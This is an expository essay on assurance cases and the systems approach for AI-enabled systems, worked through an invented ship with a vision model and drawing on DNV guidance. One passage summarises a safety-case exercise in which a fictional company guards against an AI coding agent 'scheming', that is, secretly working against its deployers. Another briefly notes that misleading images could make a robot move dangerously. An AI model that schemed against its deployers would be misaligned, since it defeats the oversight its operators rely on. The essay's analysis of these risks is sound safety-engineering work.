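# Assuring systems in which people and learned AI components act together: system modelling and assurance cases

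## What the systems approach and assurance cases are

Assurance means giving people good grounds to believe something about a system, usually that it is safe, before they depend on it. The systems approach is one way to do this. It explains and assesses a system's behaviour by how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. Both apply to any complicated piece of engineering, but they matter more when one part is a machine-learning model and people act on its output.

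Suppose a ship has a vision model that finds obstacles in camera images and passes them to an automatic navigation system, while a watch officer on the bridge supervises. The owner wants to claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog. To use invented numbers, the vision model must report a drifting boat in fog at a range of half a nautical mile, the officer must confirm or reject a proposed turn within 60 seconds, and the navigation system must then bring the ship clear within 90 seconds. At 15 knots the ship covers that distance in two minutes, but the officer and the navigation system may together take two and a half, so the ship can hit the boat even if every part meets its specification.

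### Assurance, claims and evidence

The usual definition of assurance is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard that sets the field's vocabulary. Odd Ivar Haugen's *Building Confidence* (2025) quotes the 2019 edition, and ISO (2025) has since published a second edition. Haugen works in research at DNV, a Norwegian company that classifies ships and certifies industrial equipment. Much of the thinking about assuring AI in such settings comes from DNV.

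A claim is a statement, which somebody has to support, about a property of the system. "The ship can navigate safely in fog" is a claim about safety. Other claims might concern security or, for an AI system that sorts people, fairness. Haugen treats claims as another form of requirements because each describes how the system must behave for the people it affects to accept it.

Evidence is material that an outsider can inspect, such as test results, review records, source code or training data. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For example, a thousand correct detections on pictures of foggy harbours are evidence, and the argument is the inference that the system will also detect correctly in the fog that the ship will meet next winter. That inference can be wrong even when every test result is accurate.

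An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. ISO (2019) describes the statement of claims in an assurance case, and their support through argument and evidence, as the essential concept of the 15026 series. The context is as much a part of the case as the evidence. For example, a claim about a system operating in daytime fog in a Norwegian fjord gives no grounds for confidence in that system in fog at night in the English Channel.

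Haugen separates confidence from trust. Equipment, or the people responsible for it, can merit confidence by demonstrating adequate capability. Trust concerns intentions, and only a responsible agent can earn it, by keeping to sound ethical principles over time. In these terms, a shipowner can have justified confidence in the vision model and may or may not trust the firm that supplies it.

The ship is a socio-technical system, made up of technology, people, and the organisations and rules that connect them. The idea is familiar in transport. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, describe air transport as such a system, in which human operators, technical systems and procedures interact at airlines, airports and air traffic centres. Relling, Praetorius and Hareide, in *A socio-technical perspective on the future Vessel Traffic Services*, describe the services that monitor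 shipping from shore in the same way, and expect autonomy to bring new interactions there too.

The vision model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a designer wrote. An AI-enabled system is one with at least one learned component. DNV's definition is slightly broader, covering any system that contains or relies on one or more "AI components", according to *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a trade-press summary of DNV's guidance in Operations Engineer. DNV also counts forms of automated reasoning that aren't learned as AI.

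### Weight and safety

A ship's weight is the sum of the weights of its plates, engines, crew and other parts, but its safety can't be calculated by adding up properties of the parts. G. H. Lewes, who coined the term "emergence" in 1875, drew this kind of distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that he called an effect resultant if it can be calculated by adding or subtracting its causes, with weight as the standard case, and emergent if it cannot. John Stuart Mill had earlier made much the same point using zinc chloride, which has properties that neither zinc nor hydrogen chloride has alone.

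In engineering, emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions and belongs to no single part. Blom and colleagues define it similarly. Safety fits this definition. A ship's vision model has an error rate and its officer has a reaction time, but whether these are safe depends on the ship's speed, the density of the fog, the traffic, and what the officer does while the screen shows nothing.

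Philosophers disagree about what "emergent" should mean, and the disagreement matters in practice. On the strong reading, nobody could deduce an emergent property from the lower-level facts, even in principle. If safety were emergent in that sense, modelling the ship to predict it would be pointless. On the weak reading, which is common in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if none of the parts has it and it is unexpected given what is known about those parts. Assurance is compatible only with something like the weak reading, and the property must stop being surprising once somebody has modelled the interactions. The collision with the drifting boat is emergent in this way. Adding 60 seconds to 90 is easy, but nothing in the three specifications would prompt anyone to do the sum and compare it with the ship's speed and the model's range in fog.

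### Bunge's four elements

What does such a model have to contain? Mario Bunge (1919–2020), an Argentine-Canadian philosopher and physicist, had a compact answer, and Haugen takes it from Bunge's 2003 book *Emergence and Convergence*. ISSS's *System (CESM) Model (Bunge)*, a page from a society for systems science, reproduces the wording. One may model any system *s*, at any given instant, as a quadruple:

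µ(s) = ⟨C(s), E(s), S(s), M(s)⟩

- Composition, C(s), is the collection of all the system's parts: on the ship, the cameras, the vision model, the navigation system, the rudder and engines, and the watch officer.
- Environment, E(s), is the collection of outside items that act on the parts or that the parts act on, such as fog, other vessels and the stations on shore.
- Structure, S(s), is the collection of relations among the parts, and between the parts and the environment; for instance, the vision model feeds the navigation system and the officer can overrule it.
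- Mechanism, M(s), is the collection of processes that make the system behave as it does, from the detection of a shape in an image to the officer's habit of looking at the screen before looking out of the window.

The scheme separates structure from mechanism, which people often conflate. A wiring diagram shows that the vision model feeds the navigation system, but not what happens when fog washes out the image and the model reports open water. The quadruple describes the system "at any given instant", so the ship has a new quadruple once the vision model is retrained.

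Bunge meant the scheme to apply to systems of every sort. Haugen connects it to assurance by arguing that the people a system affects need confidence in it, and that well-founded confidence rests on knowledge about the claim being made for the system. Safety is an emergent property, a point Haugen takes from Nancy Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, so justifying a safety claim requires looking at everything from which safety emerges. Haugen holds that Bunge's four elements include all of this. The assurance case then sets out the knowledge so that others can scrutinise it.

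He also pairs each element with a kind of model. Composition has an object model, which covers the components and how they relate. Structure has an agent model, which includes controllers, sensors and humans, along with their authority, responsibilities and goals. Mechanisms have a function model, which covers the operations those agents must perform. The environment needs all three models because it consists of other systems. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an undated essay built on the same scheme, gives the example of an autonomous ship, which has to predict what other ships will do, so whoever assures it must understand those ships as systems too.

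A level of abstraction is a choice of what a model represents and what it leaves out. Levels could be added indefinitely, and Haugen's rule is that the number and kind to model depend on the knowledge sought. DNV compares an operating manual with a maintenance manual. Both are models of the same machine, and neither is more correct than the other.

Haugen's version is looser than Bunge's in one respect. For Bunge, µ(s) is a model consisting of four collections that somebody writes down. Haugen calls µ(s) itself an emergent property that arises from a "conceptual interaction" among the four elements, but it is the parts of the ship that interact, not the elements of its description. This wording can lead readers to mistake a completed CESM description for a prediction. A practitioner can fill in all four elements for the ship correctly and still not know that it will hit the boat, because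 someone has to work out what the processes do together.

### The contrast with reductionism

DNV contrasts the systems approach with what it calls reductionism, the habit of attributing unsafe behaviour to failures of individual components. Its main example of reductionism is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists the components, asks how each might fail, and works out what each failure would do to the system. For the ship, the analysis would have separate entries for a broken camera, a jammed rudder, and loss of power to the navigation computer. FMEA has long been used at sea, and DNV itself, under its former name DNV GL, issued guidance on using it to verify redundancy in dynamic positioning systems, which hold a vessel in place with its thrusters.

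Critics object that FMEA starts from component failures and has no model of system behaviour. Analysts therefore have to rely mostly on experience to decide where to look, and experience is a poor guide to new technology. Whether a failure matters also depends on what the system is doing and on its surroundings, so analysts should consider each failure under every combination of the two. In a complex system, there are soon too many combinations to manage.

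Hazards can also arise when nothing has failed, which matters more for the ship. The late turn in the fog would not appear on the worksheet, because no component broke. DNV attributes such cases mostly to missing, incorrect or poorly refined requirements. It ranks these flaws among the most common causes of unsafe behaviour, but cites no figures.

An analyst also has to decide when to stop searching. Analysts who say the search is complete usually cite the number of places searched and the similarity of earlier projects. DNV objects that readers must then trust the analyst, because the method itself gives no reason to think the list is complete.

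The two views also lead to different accident investigations. An investigator who looks for a failed component or a careless operator will find one, and recommend a spare part or more training. DNV would have the investigator ask why the rest of the system did not stop a small event from growing into an accident, since a well-designed ship should survive component failures and alarms that officers miss.

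The contrast is sharper on paper than it can be in practice. An analyst who fills in the FMEA column for system effects must have some idea of how a failure spreads through the ship, though FMEA can fairly be criticised for neither supplying that idea nor testing it. DNV concedes that component analysis can be adequate for simple systems, and that reliable parts and redundancy can still be important in complex ones. It also accepts that a CESM model does not guarantee that every hazard will be found, because that depends on the rigour of the people doing the work. The method therefore still relies on the practitioner's judgement, for example to notice that the officer's glance at the screen is a process worth recording. DNV nevertheless calls the scheme "necessary and sufficient" for modelling a complex system's behaviour, but the essay does not support this claim by comparing the scheme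 with other methods.

### Where the approach stands

The systems approach was in DNV's guidance before Haugen's preprint appeared. In January 2023 the World Economic Forum's *How to trust systems with AI inside* (2023) described a draft recommended practice, which DNV had written in response to the EU's AI Act and to its customers' need for trust in such systems, and named a systems approach as a key part of it. The finished document is DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), numbered DNV-RP-0671, which came out on 1 September 2023 and runs to 73 pages. Operations Engineer lists its six principles:

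1. Stakeholder focus: find out whom the system affects and what matters to them.
2. Evidence-based argumentation: structure and present what is known about the system.
3. Systems approach: uncover emergent behaviour and properties in different contexts, in order to identify risks.
4. Risk-based approach: let uncertainty, gaps in knowledge and possible effects on stakeholders guide what needs assurance.
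5. Modularity: divide up a complex system and its argument so that several parties can work on them.
6. Lifecycle perspective: respect stakeholders' interests from the beginning of the system's life to the end.

In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a set of slides from DNV, Andreas Hafver (2025) presents the systems approach as one of several principles. It addresses complexity, while the others address frequent change, gaps in knowledge and divided responsibility.

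The Operations Engineer summary also explains why a component's test scores are not enough to show that a system is safe. The component's accuracy and robustness affect people only through the system around it, and the effect depends on how much authority the component has and how closely people oversee it. More oversight does not always mean less risk. In the invented fog case, removing the officer's confirmation would save 60 seconds, enough for the ship to clear the boat. But it would also remove the only person who might stop the ship from turning towards a real vessel because the component had detected one that wasn't there.

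The practice does not cover assurance of the organisations involved, including their management systems and work processes. This matters for socio-technical systems because, for example, a shipping company's arrangements for manning and training strongly influence how an officer uses a vision model. Confidence in those arrangements has to come from somewhere else.

DNV followed with a position paper in March 2026. In its announcement, DNV (2026) called for modelling the entire AI-enabled system, including how the AI interacts with humans, other components and its operational environment, because, it argued, examining the AI component alone cannot reveal emergent behaviour or unintended interactions. It also called for a modular risk model, structured arguments that link claims to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes. On its web page for the paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled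 Systems*, DNV argues that methods for managing AI risks already exist but need to be matched with the routines engineers use to deploy, monitor and update learned models. DNV supplies the position paper on request. To read the recommended practice, readers are asked to open an account and subscribe on DNV's Veracity platform.

DNV also sells assurance. According to Hafver's slides, it has about 15,000 employees and 100,000 customers, and its services include ship classification, certification and verification. Hafver writes on one slide that the audience might fly with "AI Airways" if they could trust it, and that assurance provides the trust. DNV therefore gains when regulators and shipowners conclude that testing the model is not enough. That conclusion may well be right, as the fog example suggests, but the case for this way of acting on it needs support from people who do not sell it.

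The essay treats AI as one example of novel technology. DNV states that the CESM scheme works for any technology, but does not model an AI-enabled system or examine an accident that involved one. Haugen's preprint is also conceptual, but it identifies a problem with relying on standards for AI. Engineers often end an argument once they have shown compliance with an international standard, because a standard should reflect good industry practice. For AI, that practice may be inadequate or may not exist, so the argument may have to continue to a more detailed level.

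The claim to work with any technology is most doubtful at M. An engineer can write down how a rudder turns a ship, but the builders of a vision model can describe its architecture and training in full and still be unable to say what in a particular foggy image makes it fail to detect a boat.

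## Setting the boundary, the claims and who must be convinced

Nobody has to look inside the vision model to begin assuring the ship. The first job is to write down what the system is, whom it can hurt and what the company wants to claim about it. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article on keeping assurance in step with a changing model, lists the four steps of DNV's recommended practice:

1. Define the assurance basis: describe the system, the stakeholders' interests and the initial claims.
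2. Plan the assurance activities: choose how to support each claim, given the risks and the gaps in knowledge.
3. Substantiate the claims: gather evidence through testing, simulation and monitoring.
4. Evaluate the risks: judge whether the evidence justifies confidence, and adapt the system if it doesn't.

The steps form a loop, so the team may return from the fourth to the first with a slower ship or a narrower claim. Mistakes in the first step are hard to catch later because testers check only the claims that somebody wrote down.

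### The ship

The running example is an invented coastal cargo ship, and all its numbers are illustrations. It has a crew of ten and sails along the Norwegian coast. The system description starts with these parts and parties:

- The ship normally sails at 15 knots.
- The vision model takes images from four cameras and reports each object it finds, with a bearing, a range and a confidence score.
- The automatic navigation system plans a turn around any object in the ship's path and shows the plan on a screen. It turns only when the officer confirms, and holds its course if the officer doesn't answer.
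- The watch officer supervises from the bridge, confirms or rejects each proposed turn, and can steer by hand at any time.
- The shipping company sets the timetable, the officers' hours and their training, and decides when to install a new version of the model.
- The model supplier trained the vision model and sells it to several shipping companies. It keeps its training images to itself.
- The other vessels range from a ferry with radar to a drifting boat with no lights and no engine.

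The description must also record who directs whom, which the next section draws as a control structure.

### Stakeholders and trade-offs

Bach's DNV article *The role of stakeholders in fostering and maintaining trust* sorts stakeholders into three groups. Primary stakeholders, such as passengers, bear the consequences of what the AI does. User stakeholders, such as remote operators and route planners, work with it directly. Non-user stakeholders, such as developers, classification societies and regulators, build or oversee it.

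These groups overlap on the ship. Bach writes that maritime users generally don't suffer directly from an AI error, but a watch officer can drown in a collision. The people in the drifting boat are also primary stakeholders, although they have no contract with anyone and will never see the screen. According to Operations Engineer, DNV places bystanders in the system's environment. They belong there in a CESM model, but the analyst must make sure the claim still covers harm to them.

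Bach's advice is based on a literature review and interviews with 19 experts, mostly from fields such as healthcare, public administration and AI companies. The expert whose field was closest to shipping worked in fishing and aquaculture. The three groups are a useful checklist for finding people, but practitioners working on maritime systems will probably need to change them.

Stakeholders also want incompatible things. Hafver presents assurance as a basis for agreeing on trade-offs, and gives accuracy against privacy as an example. The company should record each trade-off with its reason, because otherwise a later manager may undo it without knowing what it was for. An illustrative record for the ship might look like this:

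| Conflict | Decision | Reason | Who accepted it | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants 15 knots to keep its timetable; people in small boats need the ship to avoid them | 10 knots when visibility is two nautical miles or less | Leaves 30 seconds to spare after a detection at half a mile | Operations director and coastal authority | Detection range or turning time changes |
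| A lower alarm threshold finds more boats but interrupts the officer more | No more than three false alarms per watch | Above that, officers in a simulator dismissed alarms unread | Ship's master and officers' representative | The supplier changes the model |
| Assessors want video from the bridge; officers want privacy | Keep it for 30 days and never use it for appraisals | Assessors need to see how officers respond to alarms | Company and union | An investigator asks for more |

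The coastal authority appears in the first row because the people in small boats can't sign anything. At 10 knots, the ship covers half a nautical mile in 180 seconds, and the officer and the navigation system together need up to 150, which leaves the 30 seconds. This assumes that the ship still needs only 90 seconds to come clear at the lower speed. The crew would have to measure that time, because ships often respond more slowly to the rudder when they slow down.

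### Turning a phrase into a claim

DNV uses almost the same claim as an example for an autonomous ship and splits it into two parts: the vision model handles reduced visibility, and the navigation system remains robust in those conditions. Neither part covers people, although the same article lists operators who rely on automation in unsafe ways as a source of hazard, along with poor visibility, worn sensors and unfamiliar ports. Even if both parts were true of the ship at 15 knots, it would still hit the boat.

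"Safely" and "in fog" both need numbers. Hafver's slides define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so the company has to say how much harm it considers tolerable. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which they wrote for the US Defense Department, tie the main claim to a "defined scope". Within that scope, the system must achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. For the ship, the scope is its operating conditions. The company might write this, again with invented numbers:

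> For the next 12 months, the ship will collide with another vessel or run aground no more than once in 100,000 hours when it sails in Norwegian coastal waters at no more than 10 knots, in visibility of 0.5 to 2 nautical miles, with version 4 of the vision model and a qualified officer on watch.

The claim has a lower limit on visibility because a camera can't pick out a boat hidden by fog. This limit makes the claim much narrower. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, and the limit of half a nautical mile is 926 metres, so the claim covers only the thinnest fog and a good deal of mist. In thicker fog, the officer has to navigate without relying on the vision model, and the company needs a separate claim that covers both this and the moment when the officer takes over.

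The claim includes grounding because a ship that swerved to avoid every apparent obstacle might never hit another vessel but still run aground. A fuller claim would set separate rates for minor and fatal accidents, since Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of severity and probability.

The rate also needs a derivation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a trial safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000, but listed as an open defeater that they had neither derived the number nor assessed their confidence in it. For the ship, suppose similar vessels without the model have one such accident in 50,000 hours. People in other boats gain nothing from the model, so the company shouldn't raise their risk. It therefore takes the existing rate as its limit and halves it to allow for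 errors in the records.

Counting accidents would take far too long to test this claim. If the company had ten such ships, each spending 400 hours a year in these conditions, it would expect one accident in 25 years at the target rate. It therefore needs smaller claims that testers can measure sooner:

- The vision model reports a boat by the time it is half a nautical mile away in at least 99 of 100 approaches.
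- The officer responds correctly to a proposed turn within 60 seconds in at least 99 of 100 cases.
- The navigation system brings the ship clear within 90 seconds of confirmation in at least 999 of 1,000 cases.
- The whole ship, officer included, comes clear within 180 seconds of reaching half a nautical mile in at least 97 of 100 approaches.

The last claim would follow from the other three if testers measured all of them in the same conditions, but they rarely do. An officer who answers within 60 seconds in a classroom exercise may not do so after three quiet hours on the bridge at night. The company therefore has to test the last claim separately.

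It also has to connect the last claim to the accident rate. Suppose that once in every 4,000 hours the ship meets a boat dead ahead that doesn't move away. A failure rate of three in 100 then gives 0.03 ÷ 4,000 collisions an hour, or 0.75 in 100,000 hours, which leaves a quarter of the allowance for other accidents. In waters with twice as many such boats, the figure would be 1.5 and the claim would be false, even though nothing on the ship had changed.

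### Where to draw the boundary

Someone has to decide what the company is assuring and what it is taking for granted. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the description state what is inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim is in force. Three boundaries are plausible for the ship:

| Boundary | Hazards that an analyst can find | Hazards that it leaves out |
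|---|---|---|
| Vision model alone | Missed boats and false detections | A turn that comes too late; an officer who confirms without looking |
| Model and officer, with the navigation system that connects them | The late turn; an officer who stops checking or rejects a correct warning | Tiredness after long watches; pressure to keep the timetable; a new model version that nobody explained to the officer |
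| The shipping company as well | Long watches, timetable pressure, dirty cameras and updates without training | Gaps in the supplier's training images; other crews who wrongly expect the ship to give way |

The first boundary is tempting because the model comes with a score. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people working on AI routinely treat such scores as if they established safety. For a boat detector, the AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random image with a boat than to a random image without one. A detector's AUC could be 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, and would be the same whether the ship was travelling at 10 knots or 15.

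Kroll and colleagues accept that good scores are necessary but, like DNV, object that a score describes only a component, whereas accidents arise from interactions. Checking the component against its specification is not enough either, because engineers write specifications for the conditions they expect. One example Kroll and colleagues give is a healthcare model that identified high-risk patients by using past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this.

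They also describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in the KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8. The version in the new aircraft had important differences, which pilots weren't told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A shipping company would make a similar argument if it relied on a vision model's record on a competitor's ferries.

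The article draws on past disasters, so it shows that an unsafe system can contain good components, but not how often this happens. That is enough to show that a high score doesn't prove a ship is safe. It is less help in deciding how far the system boundary should extend. Kroll and colleagues include incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces" in their definition of an AI system, and no shipping company could test a claim about all of those.

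A workable rule is to put inside the boundary everything that the claim depends on and the company can change. The company then lists anything else the claim depends on as an assumption and names a person to watch it. For the ship, this points to the third boundary, since the company can change its timetable and its officers' hours. A wider boundary means more work and more people to persuade. DNV's recommended practice leaves out management systems and work processes, so the company would also need other evidence for those, such as audits of its safety management.

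Reviewers in the same organisation can also work with different boundaries without noticing. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has asked whether someone could make it move dangerously by feeding misleading images to its model.

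### A model that someone else built

Even the widest of the three boundaries excludes the model supplier. Barrett and colleagues worked through this problem with an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent that runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write code for the robots. Its safety team has to consider both mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people who deploy it.

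The team drew the boundary to include the model as RobotCorp had configured it, its permissions, the checks on its code, and changes to the robots that would limit the damage from harmful code. They put the base model, as Google supplies it, outside the boundary. RobotCorp relies on it but does not assure it.

Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the model, so the team tried to reuse it but found three obstacles. The case covered Google's internal use, where Google could assume its own oversight was in place, but a customer buys the model without that oversight. The case concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. It also had unresolved defeaters.

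RobotCorp couldn't make a case for deploying the agent as first planned. The team made one feasible by limiting the agent to product development and widening the system to include the software development process, the company's own learning and the robots' surroundings, where they could add more controls. They also replaced the decision to deploy with a less critical decision to invest in those controls and gather evidence. Moving the boundary gave the company more places to catch a failure but no more knowledge of the base model.

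This was a role-playing exercise by a team of four, with support from two others, over 12 weeks. The company was fictional and there was little evidence about whether the new controls would work, so the exercise can't show that such a boundary makes robots safer. Its account of why the supplier's case didn't transfer is more persuasive, because that case was real and anyone can check the mismatches.

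The shipping company is in much the same position. It can assure the cameras, the alarm threshold, the speed limit and the officers' training, but it can't inspect the images from which the model learned. If these included few small boats in mist, the company will find out only through its own tests or at sea. Three things can reduce the dependence:

- The supplier can provide a safety case for the model, with the conditions under which its claims hold and the known ways in which it fails. Barrett and colleagues recommend this for AI models and point out that suppliers of components for cars and railways already do something similar. Hafver's slides propose "assurance contracts" to keep one party's claims consistent with another's requirements.
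- The company can test the model itself in its own waters, and repeat the tests before it accepts a new version. RobotCorp's claim lasts only three months, and a move to another version of Gemini requires fresh validation before the agent may merge code again.
- The company can add protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as radar or a lower speed.

A contract helps only if the supplier will sign it, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information, even with a government customer.

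The watch officer doesn't automatically count as independent protection. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) warn that poor data can mislead the software and the operator at the same time. An officer who checks the model's report by looking at the same camera image may overlook a boat that the model also missed.

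### Who must be convinced, and what they require

Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in its main claim and have accepted the case for it. People can accept a weak case, so acceptance doesn't make the claim true, but the ship doesn't sail without it. The company has to convince its own management, the officers, the insurer, the classification society and the flag state (the country that registers the ship). Law and standards, many of which are changing, partly determine what they can demand.

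The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after it goes on the market. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, citing the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under the sector laws in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

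The 2028 date may not apply directly to the ship. The Act as passed in 2024 listed marine equipment and cars in a part of Annex I that is exempt from most of the high-risk duties. Instead, the EU must take those duties into account when it writes rules under the sector laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked, and the company's lawyers could start with Article 2.

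The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether an AI system is high-risk. The system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users or automate tasks don't qualify. A supplier that sold the vision model purely as an aid to the officer could therefore argue that the model isn't a safety component, although the boat would be in the same danger. For the offshore industry, Markussen and colleagues do count advisory systems as safety-related, because wrong advice can lead an operator to make a decision that causes an accident. The company should use that wider definition in its own assurance case, whatever the law requires.

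Rules for automated driving now ask for a safety case outright. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the global regulation, under which manufacturers must:

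- run a safety management system;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- document a safety case for the entire driving task; and
- monitor and report on the vehicles after deployment.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) confirms that the adopted rules centre on the safety case and the safety management system. UN News (2026) reports that the vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The ship's target similarly starts from the record of ships without the model.

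Reports differ on when the driving rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while a UNECE official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The forum voted separately on identical rules under two international agreements, which may explain the difference.

Two other documents are written for road vehicles and don't apply to ships, but an assessor can borrow questions from them. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers how to argue that an AI system in a road vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

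The international collision regulations require every ship to keep a proper look-out and travel at a speed that suits the visibility, whether or not it uses a vision model. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a separate code for autonomous ships. In 2025 it planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. The company should ask the flag state which text it applies, and whether that text covers a ship that still has an officer on watch.

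## Modelling the system when one part is learned

The shipping company has drawn its boundary around everything that the claim depends on and that the company can change, from the cameras to the officers' hours. It now needs a model of what lies inside. In Haugen's scheme, that means an object model, an agent model and a function model for the ship, and the same three for the systems around it. DNV calls CESM a "metamodel" because it is a framework from which an analyst builds models of particular systems.

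An analyst can build the models in any order, but starting with the parts is easiest because the other models refer to them.

### Composition: the object model

An object model lists the parts of a system and shows which belong to which. For the ship, it begins with the physical parts: the four cameras, the navigation computer, the screen, the rudder and the engines. It also includes the people inside the system boundary, such as the watch officers, the master and the operations director who sets the timetable.

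The vision model is made up of several pieces. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025), a paper on risk in safety-critical systems that use AI, gives as its example of an AI system a whole pipeline that prepares an image, passes it to a trained network and returns a probability for each class of object. The ship's pipeline consists of software that sharpens the camera images, the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and the threshold that a detection must pass to reach the screen. Changing any of these can change which boats appear on the officer's screen. The company's claim covers "version 4 of the vision model", so the object model should give the exact version of every piece. Otherwise the supplier could alter the sharpening software and still call the product version 4.

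Training images are harder to place in the object model. They are not kept aboard, but they are the closest equivalent the weights have to a design drawing. An engineer can compare a rudder that behaves oddly with its drawing, and somebody investigating a missed boat similarly needs to know what sort of boats the network learned from. The object model should therefore record which set of images produced the weights and that the company hasn't seen them.

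Two legal cases show why an object model should list the learned part and the components around it separately, rather than as one box labelled "AI". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a Chinese dispute over an application called AlienChat, whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures.

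AlienChat also points to a kind of part that the ship doesn't have yet, a prompt, which is the set of written instructions given to a language model. If the company added a language model to summarise nearby traffic for the officer, its prompt would be part of the system too. Someone could change one sentence of the prompt, without changing the model's weights, and get summaries that no longer mentioned small boats.

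### Structure: the agent model

In the agent model, Haugen includes people's concerns, motivation and wishes as well as the official roles of the people and machines on the ship. One form of agent model is the control structure used in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards. It is a diagram that shows which agents direct which others and get feedback from them.

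In his teaching slides, John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, describes a controller as something that acts on a process and may get feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback and other information to form beliefs about the process, called its process model. Its control algorithm then selects an action that suits those beliefs. A controller can be a computer or a person, such as a watch officer.

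From the top down, the ship's control structure looks like this:

- The flag state and the coastal authority set rules for the shipping company, which reports accidents to them.
- The shipping company gives the officers their timetable, hours, training and speed limit. It also chooses the version of the vision model and the alarm threshold. Its feedback consists of voyage logs, incident reports and video from the bridge.
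- The watch officer confirms or rejects each turn that the navigation system proposes, and can steer by hand. The officer's feedback comes from the screen and from the view through the window.
- The navigation system directs the rudder and engines once the officer confirms. Its own instruments supply the ship's position and heading, but everything it has about obstacles comes from the vision model.
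- The vision model directs nothing. It is a sensor, and passes reports up to the navigation system and the screen.
- The supplier, outside the boundary, sends new versions to the company and learns of missed boats only if the company reports them.

The vision model has no formal authority, but its output determines whether the officer is asked to act. If it misses the drifting boat, the navigation system proposes no turn and the officer has nothing to confirm or reject. The officer can still steer by hand, but nothing on the screen indicates a need to. A single miss therefore leaves both controllers with an incorrect model of the situation, and the officer's power to overrule the machine doesn't help when the machine has proposed nothing.

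The system's default behaviour also matters. Flehmig and colleagues study a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI model predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration within the next 200 seconds. The warning gives operators time to act, but if the gas reaches that concentration, an emergency shutdown starts automatically. The cargo ship has no such barrier, and it holds its course if the model fails to detect the boat or the officer doesn't answer.

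Authority can also shift after the ship enters service. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's work to AI, distinguishes the procedures that designers write from those that operators come to follow. Operators often depart from the written procedures for good reasons, such as being short of time or having first-hand experience that the designers lacked. Some departures make a system safer, so an analyst shouldn't treat every one as an error.

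In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had stressed that drivers must stay engaged. American investigators found that the design let the driver disengage for long periods and use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. They also found that the car wasn't designed to identify a truck crossing its path. An agent model based on the guidance would have shown an attentive driver supervising the car, with the authority and time to brake.

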